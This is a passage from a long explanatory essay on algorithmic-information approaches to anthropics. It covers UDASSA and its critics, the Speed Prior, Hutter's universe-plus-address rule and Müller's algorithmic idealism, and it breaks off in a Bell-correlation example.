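The opposing view also needs an argument, and a critic of UDASSA found surprisingly little in the way of one. A universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads its program from an input tape, calculates on a work tape and writes its results on an output tape. The critic used this layout to separate two assumptions:

- The work tape assumption is that the shortest programs for an observer's data make the machine simulate a world and then extract the data from it.
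- The input tape assumption is that the program itself divides in the same way, with one stretch of code for the world and another for the extraction.

The input tape assumption doesn't follow from the work tape assumption. If the work tape assumption is false, most of the weight may belong to local predictors, or to kinds of programs nobody has thought of. If only the input tape assumption is false, the data still come from a simulated world, but we can no longer compare two people in that world by holding its code fixed and measuring their addresses.

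Dai called the assumptions probably true without arguing for them. Finney's reason was that writing out every detail of an observer would take a longer program. The Mandelbrot set makes this plausible. A few lines of code can draw this endlessly detailed figure, and for a large enough region, the code and the region's coordinates take fewer bits than a list of its pixels. The critic accepted the comparison but noted that it involves only two candidates. There may be many other ways to compress the data, and one of them may be better than both.

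Another argument starts from the intuition that the simplest explanation of our experience is that we are observers in an external world. Solomonoff induction favours simple explanations, so it should favour programs that simulate such a world. The critic was more confident that we live in an external world than that this is the simplest explanation of our experience. Ordinary intuitions about simplicity are little help in judging whether solipsism is simpler than its denial. If we use the universal prior to define simplicity, we must again ask which program is shortest, which was the original question. Some readers had taken this argument from a 2011 post by Christiano, but he told the critic that he did not straightforwardly endorse its two assumptions.

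One could also argue, without appealing to simplicity, that we are observers in a world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, so it must converge on programs that simulate the world. The critic suspected that this begs the question. Someone who wonders whether the theory favours solipsism can't assume both that solipsism is false and that the theory always finds the truth. Convergence would not settle the matter anyway, because it cannot distinguish between two programs that always make the same predictions.

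The input tape assumption looks even weaker. A program might save bits by interleaving the code for the world with the code for the address, or by using the same code for both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world's code takes 400 bits, an ordinary address takes another 400, and an instruction to reuse the world's code as a coordinate takes only 20. Whoever was at that coordinate would have 2^380 times the weight of an ordinary inhabitant, for reasons unrelated to their experience.

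The critic considered the work tape assumption the safer of the two. None of these doubts favours local predictors in particular. Nobody has written a local predictor for a lifetime of human data, or a universe program with a working address, so nobody can compare their lengths directly.

### Charging for computing time

The universal prior penalises a hypothesis only for its description length, which does not depend on how long its program runs. The LessWrong post *Efficient Induction* distinguishes this length from two other things that a prior could penalise: the size of the hypothesis's universe and the computational complexity of the rule that updates that universe.

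In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a prior that also penalises slow computation. It rests on the postulate that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t (Schmidhuber, 2003, *The New AI*). In a lecture published by Serious Science as *Speed Prior*, he compared this to the files on an ordinary computer, where most take microseconds to compute, a few take hours, and very few take days.

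The Speed Prior of a string x is the probability that the output of the following random procedure begins with x. A machine starts with an empty program and a time limit of one step. Whenever it exceeds the limit, a coin flip either doubles the limit or ends the run. Whenever it needs a new program bit, another coin flip supplies one, and the time limit halves.

Consider a program of ℓ bits that needs T steps. The coin has to supply the right ℓ bits, which happens with probability 2^(−ℓ). The limit must double ℓ times to make up for the halvings and about log₂ T more times to reach T. The program therefore contributes roughly

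2^(−2ℓ) / T.

This prior counts a program's length twice and adds one bit to the penalty for every doubling of its running time. The time penalty is small for most computations. Even 10^120 steps add only about 399 bits.

The state of a quantum system of n particles with two possible values each, however, has 2^n amplitudes. A classical computer that tracks them all needs at least 2^n steps, so the penalty is at least n bits. If n is Lloyd's 10^90, an exact simulation of the observable universe has a penalty of about 10^90 bits. A program that lists the observer's lifetime of data is 2.5 × 10^16 bits long. Its length counts double, giving 5 × 10^16 bits, and its running time adds fewer than a hundred more. On these figures, even this crude local program has a far lower total than the simulation of the universe.

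This depends on there being no fast classical method for simulating quantum systems, which the LessWrong post *a computational complexity argument for many worlds* describes as generally accepted but unproved. Schmidhuber did not use the Speed Prior to argue for local predictors, though he did write that the fastest way of computing an observer essentially determines where that observer is most likely to be. But in a 2012 talk, published as *In the beginning was the code* (Schmidhuber, 2013), he said that a program for a universe like ours without you in it would probably be longer and slower than the program that includes you. He evidently expected the fastest way of computing an observer to involve computing a universe.

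A hypothesis can also fall between an exact universe and a list of data. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, suspected that a prior of this sort would favour a program that computes your brain in detail and approximates everything else. (BQP and BPP are the classes of problems that quantum and classical computers can solve efficiently.) Such a program might draw distant stars as points of light and use quantum mechanics only where an instrument would reveal the difference. It could be described as either an approximate universe or an elaborate local predictor. The time penalty is therefore a much weaker argument against having an outside world at all than against simulating everything exactly.

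The penalty also depends on which computer we use to measure time. Lloyd's figures are lower limits on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. If about 10^120 quantum operations are enough, the penalty falls from 10^90 bits to about 400. *A computational complexity argument for many worlds* argues for a classical computer as the standard, because quantum computation is more complicated to specify and a prior shouldn't depend on what physicists have discovered. The commenter who suspected that only brains would get a detailed simulation objected that classical Turing machines are hardly the simplest computers in any cosmic sense, because they are not reversible in time, unlike the microscopic laws of physics.

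The two posts also reach opposite conclusions about many-worlds. *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* argues that after N two-way splits, a classical computer has 2^N versions of you to update. Each version then comes exponentially late in the computation and has very little weight, so your existence is evidence against many-worlds. The other post divides the number of observers by the computing time. This favours many-worlds, because a classical simulation of quantum physics that takes observers from only one branch wastes nearly all of its work, while one that takes them from every branch produces observers roughly in proportion to the work done. Both posts penalise slow programs, but they disagree because only the second counts producing more observers in a program's favour.

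### The forecast about quantum computers

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber used the Speed Prior to make a testable prediction that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would use exponentially growing resources. In the 2012 talk he called quantum computation "sexy, but dead" and gave 15 as the largest number that a quantum computer had factored. His prediction in the Serious Science lecture was narrower. He still expected universal machines able to break cryptographic codes to fail, but he said that machines that simulate quantum systems may work nicely. He said the same of adiabatic machines, which reach an answer by slowly changing the conditions on a quantum system.

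The broad version of the forecast now looks wrong. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (December 2025), quantum devices can now perform some tasks beyond the most powerful conventional supercomputers. The narrower version was still open at the start of 2026, since no quantum computer had yet factored a number as large as those used to protect real messages. Theory gives little reason to expect failure, because physicists had established by late 1996 that a noisy quantum computer can efficiently simulate an ideal one if the noise is neither too strong nor too strongly correlated.

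The quantum devices built so far are weaker evidence against the Speed Prior than against the forecast. Tracking 50 quantum bits takes about 2^50 amplitudes, so the prior penalizes a world containing a calculation on that scale by roughly 50 extra bits. Good laboratory evidence can easily outweigh that. The penalty could reach thousands of bits for a machine that kept thousands of quantum bits working together. One participant in a 2002 mailing-list discussion said that a firm believer in the Speed Prior who saw such a machine working would have to conclude that they were hallucinating. For most people, that would be a reason to give up the prior, or at least to measure time on a quantum computer.

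Later mathematical work suggests the same weakness. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) proved that a variant of the Speed Prior can predict data from any distribution whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. Fair coin flips meet this condition, but the output of a large quantum computer might not, in which case the theorem would not guarantee that the prior could learn to predict it.

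### The same arguments without chance

Suppose that the half-silvered mirror were a device that prints the binary digits of π, and that everything else in the universe were also deterministic. The universe program would have no random results to list, which would remove the 10^90 bits and the argument from noise that depends on them. The solipsism argument would be unaffected, because Solomonoff induction would still score programs only on the observer's data. The doubts about the two tapes would also remain. A program for a deterministic universe would still have to include the observer's address, and the shortest description of one inhabitant's data might still leave out the rest of the universe.

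The argument from computing time depends on quantum mechanics but not on chance. A classical computer that tracks every amplitude needs exponentially many steps whether or not measurement results are random. In a deterministic classical world, such as a grid of cells that each follow a fixed rule, a computation of 10^120 steps would incur a penalty of about 400 bits, so a local predictor's speed would give it little advantage.

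## The view that the best hypothesis is a universe plus an address

A local predictor saves the bits that an address would take. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter argues that a theory of the universe can't save those bits. Over the centuries, theories have described larger and larger universes, and beyond some size they predict nothing unless they also specify where the observer is.

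### A universe that contains every record

Joining the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, ...) gives an endless string that begins 11011100101110111. The decimal version is called Champernowne's number. A few lines of code can print the binary string, which contains every finite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the history of our universe is finite and someone encoded it in binary as a very detailed film, the string would contain that film too. The few lines of code would then generate everything that has ever happened or will happen, which is what physicists ask of a theory of everything.

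This theory predicts nothing. For example, the ten photon results 1001011100 are the number 604 in binary. If the next result is 0, the record becomes 1208, and if it is 1, 1209. Both numbers are in the string, so an observer who knows only that the record occurs somewhere can't say which result comes next. To find the right place, the observer needs the index 604, which in binary is the record itself. Some strings also appear earlier, across the boundary between two numbers, but by the counting argument most strings have no address much shorter than themselves. Hutter concludes that a theory of this kind is closer to a theory of nothing.

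More respectable theories have a milder form of the problem. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed that black holes produce new universes with different properties. Hutter remarks that this theory explains why a universe like ours exists but predicts little until someone specifies which universe we are in.

Some attempts to avoid addresses fail for the same reason. Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* discusses a proposal by the statistician Radford Neal to judge a theory by how probable it makes the existence of someone with exactly our evidence. In a large enough multiverse that probability is 1 whatever the laws are, because random fluctuations will somewhere produce a brain with that evidence. Tomasik considers treating ourselves as equally likely to be any of the observers we can't distinguish from ourselves, but finds that this helps determine only where we are within a given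 multiverse, not which multiverse exists. An address measured in bits can help with both, because its length is added to the length of the laws.

### One total for two programs

A complete theory, in Hutter's sense, specifies the initial conditions, the rule by which the state evolves, the observer's location, the random noise, and the observer's perceptual abilities. Leaving noise aside at first, he divides the rest between two programs. The universe program q contains the initial conditions and the evolution rule, and outputs the whole history of the universe. The observer program s reads that history and extracts one observer's data. Hutter pictures the observer as a video camera, so s must specify where the camera is, which way it points and what it can register.

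Among all pairs whose output matches the observations so far, he selects the pair with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s).

The Champernowne universe has a tiny q but an enormous s, so its total is larger than that of ordinary physics. A program that runs every possible program is an intermediate case. It generates every computable universe, including ours, but an observer must still specify which program generates our universe, which takes as many bits as stating the laws of physics directly. The total exceeds that of ordinary physics only by the few bits needed to run all programs.

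To justify preferring short programs, Hutter assumes that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some large length L. Adding bits that the machine never reads doesn't change what a program does, so a program of length l has about 2^(L−l) longer versions. We are therefore about a thousand times as likely to be in a universe whose program is ten bits shorter.

The rule doesn't show that a universe program is better than a local predictor. We can replace the observer program in any pair with one that ignores the universe supplied to it, runs q internally and then applies s. The universe program can then be almost empty, and the total length grows by only a constant. The sum therefore can't establish whether there is a world outside the observer, and Hutter lists an objective world among his assumptions. He suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair might be evidence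 for such a world, but whether the best pair has one could depend on a difference of a few bits, which varies with the choice of machine.

### How long are the laws of physics?

Hutter estimates the length of q by counting pages. The equations of gravity and the standard model, which covers all known particles and the other forces, fit on one page along with their twenty or so constants. The meanings of the symbols take a second page, and the underlying mathematics, from numbers to sets, takes a third. Turning this into a working program might bring the total to ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He guesses that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. His breakdown has no separate entry for the initial conditions, so these figures hold only if the universe started in a simple state.

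Other estimates are much smaller because they count less. Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh, in *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it*, put the unexplained information in the standard model at roughly 200 bits. They count the bits needed to state each constant as precisely as physicists know it, so a constant known to one part in a thousand counts for about ten bits, and they add a few bits if its size is surprising. The constants account for 143 to 155 bits, and the choice of particles and symmetries accounts for most of the rest. They deliberately leave out the information needed to define a quantum field theory, which they expect to be huge.

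Sean Carroll makes a similar calculation in *Our simple little universe* for the ten constants of physics and cosmology that matter to human life. At three digits each, they take about 100 bits in total. He later raised the allowance to about 15 bits each because the constants differ in magnitude. He also takes the framework as given. If all these figures are roughly right, the measured constants make up only about one per cent of the universe program, and the rest is mathematics and code.

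The constants would need more bits to fit more data, though not many more. According to Hutter, n observations typically justify about half of log₂ n bits per constant. A lifetime of data, assumed earlier to be 2.5 × 10^16 bits, would therefore justify about 27 bits per constant, or about 545 bits for twenty constants.

### When a longer address is worth paying for

Hutter locates a person by sorting the objects in the universe and giving their positions in the list. He assumes that about 3 × 10^22 stars have existed so far, so specifying the Sun takes 75 bits. Specifying the Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and specifying one of seven billion people takes 33. The total is 111 bits, less than one per cent of even his shorter estimate for physics.

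This leaves out the code that recognises a star, a planet or a person in the raw output of a physics simulation. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) applies Hutter's scheme to minds and expects most of the observer program to consist of such code. The rule for deciding what belongs on a list of minds may be long, even though the number that selects one mind from the list is short.

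Hutter tests his rule on the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred model of the planets, using the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Earth-centred model describes the sky almost as astronomers see it, so its observer program is simple. The Sun-centred model has a simpler universe program, but its observer program must convert positions around the Sun into directions seen from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one would win exactly when

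Length(q_Earth) − Length(q_Sun) > Length(s_Sun) − Length(s_Earth).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Earth-centred model needs 3,000 bits for the universe program and 200 for the observer program, a total of 3,200. The Sun-centred model needs 2,000 and 500, a total of 2,500. It is shorter overall because its universe program saves 1,000 bits, while the conversion in its observer program adds only 300. If the conversion had added 1,100 bits, the Earth-centred model would have been shorter.

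Neither model was perfect, so Hutter adds a table of corrections to each total. If the tables list 10,000 positions and the Earth-centred model needs one more bit of correction for each, its corrections take 10,000 extra bits. The conversion adds its 300 bits only once, however many positions there are. A longer address is therefore easiest to justify when its theory keeps making better predictions.

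### Adding noise

For theories that give only probabilities, Hutter replaces the universe program with a distribution Q(u) over possible universes, and the observer program with S(o|u), the probability of observing o in universe u. The probability of the observations is then

P(o) = the sum over all universes u of S(o|u) · Q(u),

and the quantity to minimise is

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(o)|.

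Suppose a mirror lets through two thirds of the photons and the camera misreads one result in ten. There are two possible universes for a single photon, one in which it passes and one in which it bounces off. The camera records a pass with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63. A recorded pass therefore has 0.66 noise bits, and a recorded bounce has 1.45. The last term has the same role as the correction table.

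For the million photons at the half-silvered mirror, the last term is a million bits, more than six times Hutter's estimate for a naive program of all known physics. The photon record is a very small part of what one person observes. Hutter notes that quantum theory adds "huge additive constants" in this way to otherwise elegant theories, although he doubts that the noise is truly random. The constants don't affect a comparison between two theories that give the data the same probability.

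### Directions through chance events

Christiano's 2011 account of UDASSA puts these bits in the address. He wrote that the directions for finding an observer include how to navigate the universe's random events. If the last coin you saw landed heads, your address must include that result. The version of you who saw tails has an equally long address, so the two have the same weight. For the photon record, the address grows from Hutter's 111 bits to a little over a million, as it does for nearly every other record of a million results.

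In the discussion of an earlier post, *anthropics in a tegmark multiverse*, Christiano summed up the shortest explanation of his own thoughts as "Here is the universe. Within the universe, here is this dude." One participant replied that a universe and a pointer together determine the observer's mental state, so the state alone can't be more complex than the pair, and a prior that favours simplicity should favour the state without the universe. Christiano answered that his prior applied to the mental state alone, and he called his approach a kind of solipsism. But he expected the shortest program for that state to work by generating a universe first, in which case the two descriptions have the same length. The participant observed that one of them had treated this as obviously true and the other as obviously false, without either giving much of an argument. Christiano's later reluctance to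 endorse the two tape assumptions applies to this account too.

### Copies and infinite universes

If a universe contains two copies of you, two addresses lead to the same experience. If the addresses are equally long, the two copies together have twice the weight of one. Adding the second copy therefore has the same effect as shortening a single copy's address by one bit. *Summary of UDASSA* reaches the same result with infinitely many imaginary machines that run all possible programs, where an experience's weight is the fraction of machines that output it. Finney concludes that even exact copies add to an experience's weight.

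Infinitely many copies can't all have equal probability, because the probabilities would add up to infinity if each were positive and to zero otherwise. Weighting copies by their addresses avoids this problem because the addresses can't all be short. Christiano gives the example of an experience at a time step whose number has 56 digits. Writing that number in binary takes 185 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the addresses in one universe add up to at most 1, even if the universe is infinite.

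This also helps with brains that form by random fluctuation, which could vastly outnumber evolved ones in a universe that lasts long enough. Let p be the probability that a fluctuation at any given address matches your experience. The expected weight of all such matches is p times the sum of the weights of the addresses. That sum is at most 1, so the expected weight is at most p, no matter how many matches there are. The critic of UDASSA compares the situation to a world that contains one copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal and another in a library of all possible books. "The book on the pedestal" is a short address, while the address of the copy in the library is about as long as the play.

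UDASSA gives weights to observer-moments but doesn't connect them into lives. Dai described someone who is copied once, after which the copy is copied again. The original person might expect to remain the original with probability 1/2, because the first copying produced two people, or 1/3, because there are three people at the end. UDASSA doesn't determine which is right, because it doesn't define what it means for one observer-moment to become a particular later one.

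### Places that are easy to describe

The view can handle infinite universes only because it gives some copies of an observer more weight than others, and this inequality is hard to accept in ordinary cases. The critic imagines someone who wakes up twice, once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other awakening. Suppose that room 1 has a short enough address to get three times the weight of room 2. At each awakening, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. With probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the bet has an expected gain of $5, so the person accepts it both times and always loses $40 in total.

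A defender can reply that door numbers probably play no part in the shortest address, and that since nobody knows which features do, it is sensible to treat the rooms as equally likely. This restores the ordinary answers in everyday cases, but the same ignorance means the theory yields no definite recommendations in unusual ones. The approach also fails for infinitely many rooms, because they can't all be equally likely.

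Dai considered another reply, which interprets the weights as how much a person cares about each observer-moment. The person can then be right about how often they will wake up in room 2 and still accept the bet, because they care less about what happens there. The critic thought this ethically dubious, since the suffering in room 2 is just as real.

Landmarks raise a similar worry. A reader asked Christiano whether being near a supermassive black hole would make an observer more probable, because an address could start from it. He agreed that the theory predicts such effects but thought this one would be small, because a program has to specify what a supermassive black hole is. A landmark shortens an address only if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves. If recognising black holes took 300 bits, for example, using one as a landmark could not shorten a 111-bit address.

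### The choice of machine

All of these comparisons depend on the machine that runs the programs. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem, which puts a constant limit on the difference the choice of machine can make. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) attributes this constant to the need to simulate one machine on another. A participant in the discussion of *anthropics in a tegmark multiverse* objected that the constant is large enough to make the theory fit almost any laws of physics.

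The constant can also change the relative weight of two people. Suppose Alice and Bob both have 111-bit addresses on some machine. A second machine jumps straight to Alice if the address begins with 0, and otherwise reads the remaining digits as the first machine would. Alice's address takes 1 bit on this machine and Bob's takes 112, so she has about 10^33 times his weight. The two machines still satisfy the invariance theorem.

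Leuenberger requires the machine to be one of the simplest universal computers, which would exclude the second machine because it has Alice's address built in. But measuring a machine's simplicity requires another language, and even two reasonable machines might need a 200-bit program to imitate each other, which is longer than either person's address. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney defends the universal prior as perhaps the only natural choice, because it is within a constant factor of the alternatives, including versions defined by other machines. But a constant factor can still be very large, such as 10^33. Christiano said in the earlier discussion that he had no idea how to choose a machine.

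How much the constant matters depends on the size of the difference between the hypotheses being compared. A constant of a few hundred bits can't make up for the Champernowne universe's long address if that address takes anything like 10^90 bits, but it can easily reverse a comparison between two inhabitants of the same universe.

### Thick computers and simulated minds

Christiano used UDASSA to settle a puzzle about simulated minds. A computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of you, and someone then separates it into two layers that each run the same simulation. If the thick computer counts as one mind, the separation creates a second, but it is hard to say when, because each layer might have been able to run alone all along, or the layers might keep checking each other after they part. On Christiano's account, the thick computer counts double from the start because a separate address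 leads to each layer, so separating the layers does not change how much they count.

Dai objected that this view makes the thickness of the computer simulating you matter too much. Moving you from a computer two atoms thick to one that is one atom thick would halve your weight, and so would flipping a coin and shutting down the simulation on tails. The view therefore implies that you should be indifferent between the two, even though you wouldn't notice the move.

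One answer is that an address could be a program that finds the computer at an early time and then follows it, rather than a plain coordinate. Such a program hardly changes if the computer later loses a layer, so the mind keeps nearly all its weight. If the computer divides into two working halves, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, and each half gets half the weight. But weight then depends on history, so a thin computer that was once thick and lost a layer would have about twice the weight of an identical one produced by division. The type of address also affects the result in Dai's case of repeated copying, where addresses that follow each division give the original a weight of 1/2, while equally long coordinates give it 1/3.

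Leuenberger imagines that a scientist scans you and runs a copy of you in a simulated room, and neither version can tell which one it is. Each room has a red door and a blue door. If you are the original, the red door gets you a large sum of money and the blue door gets you nothing. If you are the copy, the red door leads to torture and the blue door to a painless end. Leuenberger argues that a program can read a mind fairly directly from the movement of charges in a brain. To read the simulated mind, the program must also interpret layers of software before it finds anything that represents a neuron. If this takes only 20 extra bits, you are about a million times more likely to be the original. He expects the real difference to be far greater and advises taking the red door.

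If the difference were 20 bits, a million simulated copies would restore even odds. If it were more than 399 bits, no number of copies up to Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations would be enough. The difference may be smaller than Leuenberger thinks, though, because the scientist's source code and manuals are part of the same universe. A program that could find and use them there wouldn't need to contain the software itself.

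## The view that the observer's state comes first and no universe is assumed

Hutter had to list an objective world among his assumptions, because he could not establish that there is one from his rule for comparing programs. The physicist Markus Müller drops the assumption. His theory contains only observer states and the chances of passing from one to the next, and he tries to use these to explain why observers seem to live in a world with simple laws. The journal Quantum published the technical version, *Law without law*, in 2020. Müller has since developed the theory under the name "algorithmic idealism".

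### The postulate

An observer state is a finite string of bits that encodes everything an observer currently perceives and remembers, consciously or not. *Law without law* compares it to a raw dump of the information in a brain at one moment. Every string counts as a state, and most have nothing to do with people or animals. An observer in state x will next be in state x0 or x1, and the chance that the new bit is b is

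P(b|x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

where M is the universal prior. Dividing by the sum makes the two chances add up to 1. To find the chance of a longer continuation, we multiply the chances of its bits.

In Solomonoff induction, someone uses these numbers to make predictions. Müller treats them as objective chances, like the chance that an atom will decay. His example is an insect crawling over the edge of a table. It has a large chance of passing into a state of falling, even if it is too simple to believe anything or calculate a probability. Only the observer's present state affects the chances. The planet the observer seems to stand on affects them only through the traces it has left in that state.

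For an observer who has recorded a million photons, the chance that the next result is a 1 is very close to 1/2, because universal induction converges on the probabilities of a fair coin. Randomness is not a problem for the theory, since its only law is probabilistic. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) gives much the same reply that cousin_it received to the objection that a universal prior should make experience simple, which is that the observer should expect a simple process rather than simple results.

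Under the formula, a state can only grow, so the observer never forgets anything. Müller considers this a defect and would prefer a law that also allows a state to lose information, but he has not yet found one that preserves his theorems.

### From a record to a world

The derivation starts by showing that regularities tend to persist. Suppose a computer can check whether a state has a certain property, and any state that has it can be extended to another that does. One such property is that at least 90% of the bits are 1s. *Law without law* proves that if the property has held at every step so far, the chance that it fails at the next step tends to zero as the number of steps grows. The chances of failure along an unbroken run also have a finite sum, so an observer whose states have had the property for long enough will probably keep it.

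The main theorem extends this from single properties to whole sets of probabilistic laws. Let μ be any computable measure, meaning a process whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any accuracy and which never stops producing bits. Then, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)),

P(b|x₁…xₙ) − μ(b|x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n grows, for b = 0 and b = 1.

In the usual convergence theorem, μ generates the data and the observer's predictions approach μ. Here only the universal prior generates the data, but the observer's actual chances may still come to approximate μ. Müller calls this result "inverse Solomonoff induction".

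The proof combines the usual convergence theorem with the bound M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x). The records on which the predictions converge have total probability 1 under μ, so the universal prior M gives them at least 2^(−K(μ)). If the fair coin takes 10 bits to describe, an observer's record has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of settling permanently into fair coin flips.

This is a lower limit, and for a world like ours it is extremely low. Müller notes that the description of μ must cover the observer's place in the world as well as the world's laws. With Hutter's lower estimate of 16,000 bits for physics and his 111 bits for a person, the theorem guarantees a probability of only 2^(−16,111). It therefore explains why laws are simple much better than it explains why there are stars and people. The reply that an endless run of coin flips contains nobody who could ask about physics relies on a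 fact about observers that the theorem doesn't supply. Müller also doesn't know whether some computable process takes hold with probability 1, but he assumes in the rest of the theory that one does.

Once an observer's states have come to follow a process μ, a program of K(μ) bits produces them when a machine runs it with random bits as further input. The machine's memory contains much besides the observer's state, and Müller identifies this larger computation with the external world. The computation follows short, fixed rules, but its random input makes it unpredictable in detail. An observer who works backwards through it will find simpler and simpler states until they reach its start, which they may call the Big Bang. Kolmogorov complexity behaves much like entropy, so Müller thinks this simple start also explains why our universe began with low entropy.

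He does not expect anyone to discover tapes or memory cells in nature, because very different computations can produce the same chances. He also does not think the world is safe to ignore just because it is secondary. A falling brick still matters to an observer whose chances of feeling pain follow a computation that contains the brick.

The theorem guarantees a short program but doesn't show that the program's memory contains anything like galaxies. If the shortest program were a local predictor, the observer's "external world" would consist of that predictor's internal workings. Müller therefore needs something like the work tape assumption to conclude that the world resembles the one physics textbooks describe.

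The chances in Müller's theory come from all programs together, so they would be the same whichever program was shortest. Someone who favours local predictors, by contrast, makes a claim about which program is shortest. Müller's theory also differs from a universe-plus-address hypothesis, which starts with a world and then locates the observer in it. Müller starts with the observer's state, and the world and the address appear together in the program for μ, if they appear at all.

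### Do two observers share a world?

Suppose Alice's chances have settled into a process of this kind, and her world contains a friend, Bob. Her world gives probabilities for what will happen to the Bob she sees. The postulate separately gives chances for whoever is in Bob's state. Physicists normally assume that the two sets of probabilities agree, but Müller has to prove it.

*Law without law* proves that, as Bob's record grows, the two sets of probabilities converge with probability 1, as calculated from Alice's world. The theorem assumes that Bob's state can be computed from Alice's world, that it never loses a bit, and that its growth may pause but never ends.

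If Bob's record is too simple, the probabilities can differ widely. Müller calls the Bob in Alice's world a "probabilistic zombie" in that case. Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watch the sun rise, while an observer in Bob's state would probably experience something else. Müller conjectures that this happens when the complexity of Bob's state is much smaller than the number of bits needed to describe Alice's world and find Bob in it.

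By Hutter's figures, that threshold is about 16,000 bits. If Bob's senses deliver ten million bits per second and only one bit in a thousand is unpredictable, he passes the threshold in under two seconds. The code for recognising a person could raise it greatly, but an adult friend would probably still be far above it.

Müller now prefers the term "changeling", because "zombie" wrongly suggests a being without consciousness. He imagines an isolated computer simulation with an inhabitant named Charlie, whose experience so far fits the simulation's simple laws. The programmer then places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside Charlie's house and sees a simulated Charlie react with astonishment. But the probabilities of what Charlie experiences next depend only on her state before the intervention. Nothing in that state suggested a rabbit, so she will probably continue to experience a world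 without one. The astonished being on the screen is as conscious as Charlie was and remembers Charlie's life, but few paths through the possible states lead to her.

This example shows why the theory is more than advice about prediction. In an ordinary world, a local predictor would give Charlie a low probability of seeing the rabbit and turn out to be wrong. Under Müller's postulate, that low probability is her actual chance of seeing it.

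Death also makes Bob's chances differ from those in Alice's world, because the postulate always gives him a next state. If a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob, Alice will probably see him die, but the present formula, taken literally, implies that he survives with all his memories. Müller suspects that this is a side effect of the ban on forgetting, and he makes no prediction about what Bob would experience.

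### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by random fluctuation, with false memories. *Law without law* considers a universe with one Bob on a planet and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly his state, x. The Bob on the planet will go on having ordinary experiences, while the Boltzmann brains are about to have very strange ones. If each copy counted equally, Bob should give odds of 10^90 to 1 that his next experience will be strange.

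Müller compares the chance of each continuation given x, regardless of how many copies exist. A fairly simple program can follow the Bob on the planet, and given that planet's history, it is reasonably likely to output x. There are two obvious ways to write a program that follows a Boltzmann brain instead. It could search the universe in some simple order and output whatever observer state it finds, which makes the program short but extremely unlikely to output x. Or it could search specifically for a fluctuation in state x, which guarantees the right output but requires the program to contain a full description of x. Either way, the Boltzmann brain's continuation gets far less weight, so Bob should expect life on the planet to continue.

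UDASSA gives a similar answer for much the same reason, but it divides Bob's weight among the places where his state occurs. Müller instead identifies Bob with the state x, which the planet and the fluctuations all contain, so Bob is not at any one of these places and the question of which brain he "really" is has no answer. Cosmologists therefore cannot reject a model of the universe merely because it contains far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary ones. The argument is partly an estimate, because it relies on the conjectured threshold for zombies and considers only a few ways of finding a fluctuation.

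### Simulated minds

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, opens with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate them after death. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor answers that there is a human now and there will be a computer later, and that there is nothing more to know. Müller thinks physics leaves something out, because the patient will experience one thing or another, and no list of facts about the brain and the computer gives the probability of each.

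*Law without law* argues that the ethics of running a simulation depend on whether information from outside enters it. On this view, running a closed simulation only displays a world that exists mathematically in any case, much as a documentary displays a war. The decision to run it harms nobody inside, even if it contains torture, and nobody dies when it stops. But if the programmers intervene or talk to the inhabitants, the best short description of the inhabitants' states eventually has to include the programmers. The programmers' choices then affect what the inhabitants are likely to experience, so cruelty to a simulated person becomes real cruelty.

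Müller concedes that shutting down a closed simulation changes its inhabitants' chances by an "unimaginably tiny amount", because it removes one of the ways to generate their data. Suppose a simulated world and an address in it take 5,000 bits (an invented figure). A program that reaches the same data by simulating our universe and then finding the computer takes more than 16,000 bits, so it adds less than one part in 2^11,000 to the weight. UDASSA would give the same ratio, since it uses the same prior. The change is this tiny only if the simulated world is much simpler than ours, and it would be reckless to decide what to do to simulated people on this basis.

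The patient is a harder case, because the shortest description of their memories probably involves our world. Müller tentatively suggests that they may experience the simulation, and his advice is to "be hopeful", but he thinks a complicated paradise designed around their wishes would make this unlikely. He also suggests that they might not have needed to pay the company, because the simulated world exists mathematically whatever the company does.

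### Forgetting and Bell correlations

It is not obvious how the apparent world could produce the correlations of quantum theory if it is an ordinary computation with random input. In a Bell experiment, two distant people each choose one of two settings, 0 or 1, and get a result of +1 or −1. For each pair of settings, they average the product of their results. They then add the averages for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) and subtract the one for (1,1). If the results come from instructions that the particles carried from a common source, the total cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory allows up to 2√2 (about 2.83). No-signalling, the restriction that neither person can send the other a message, allows up to 4.

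*Law without law* shows how forgetting could break the limit of 2. The argument assumes that a state can lose its last bit, that the next state depends only on the present one, and that an external world still emerges. Suppose that each run uses one of these four sets of instructions, chosen with equal probability:

| Alice, setting 0 | Alice, setting 1 | Bob, setting 0 | Bob, setting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
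| +1 | none | +1 | +1 |
| none | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| none | −1 | −1 | +1 |
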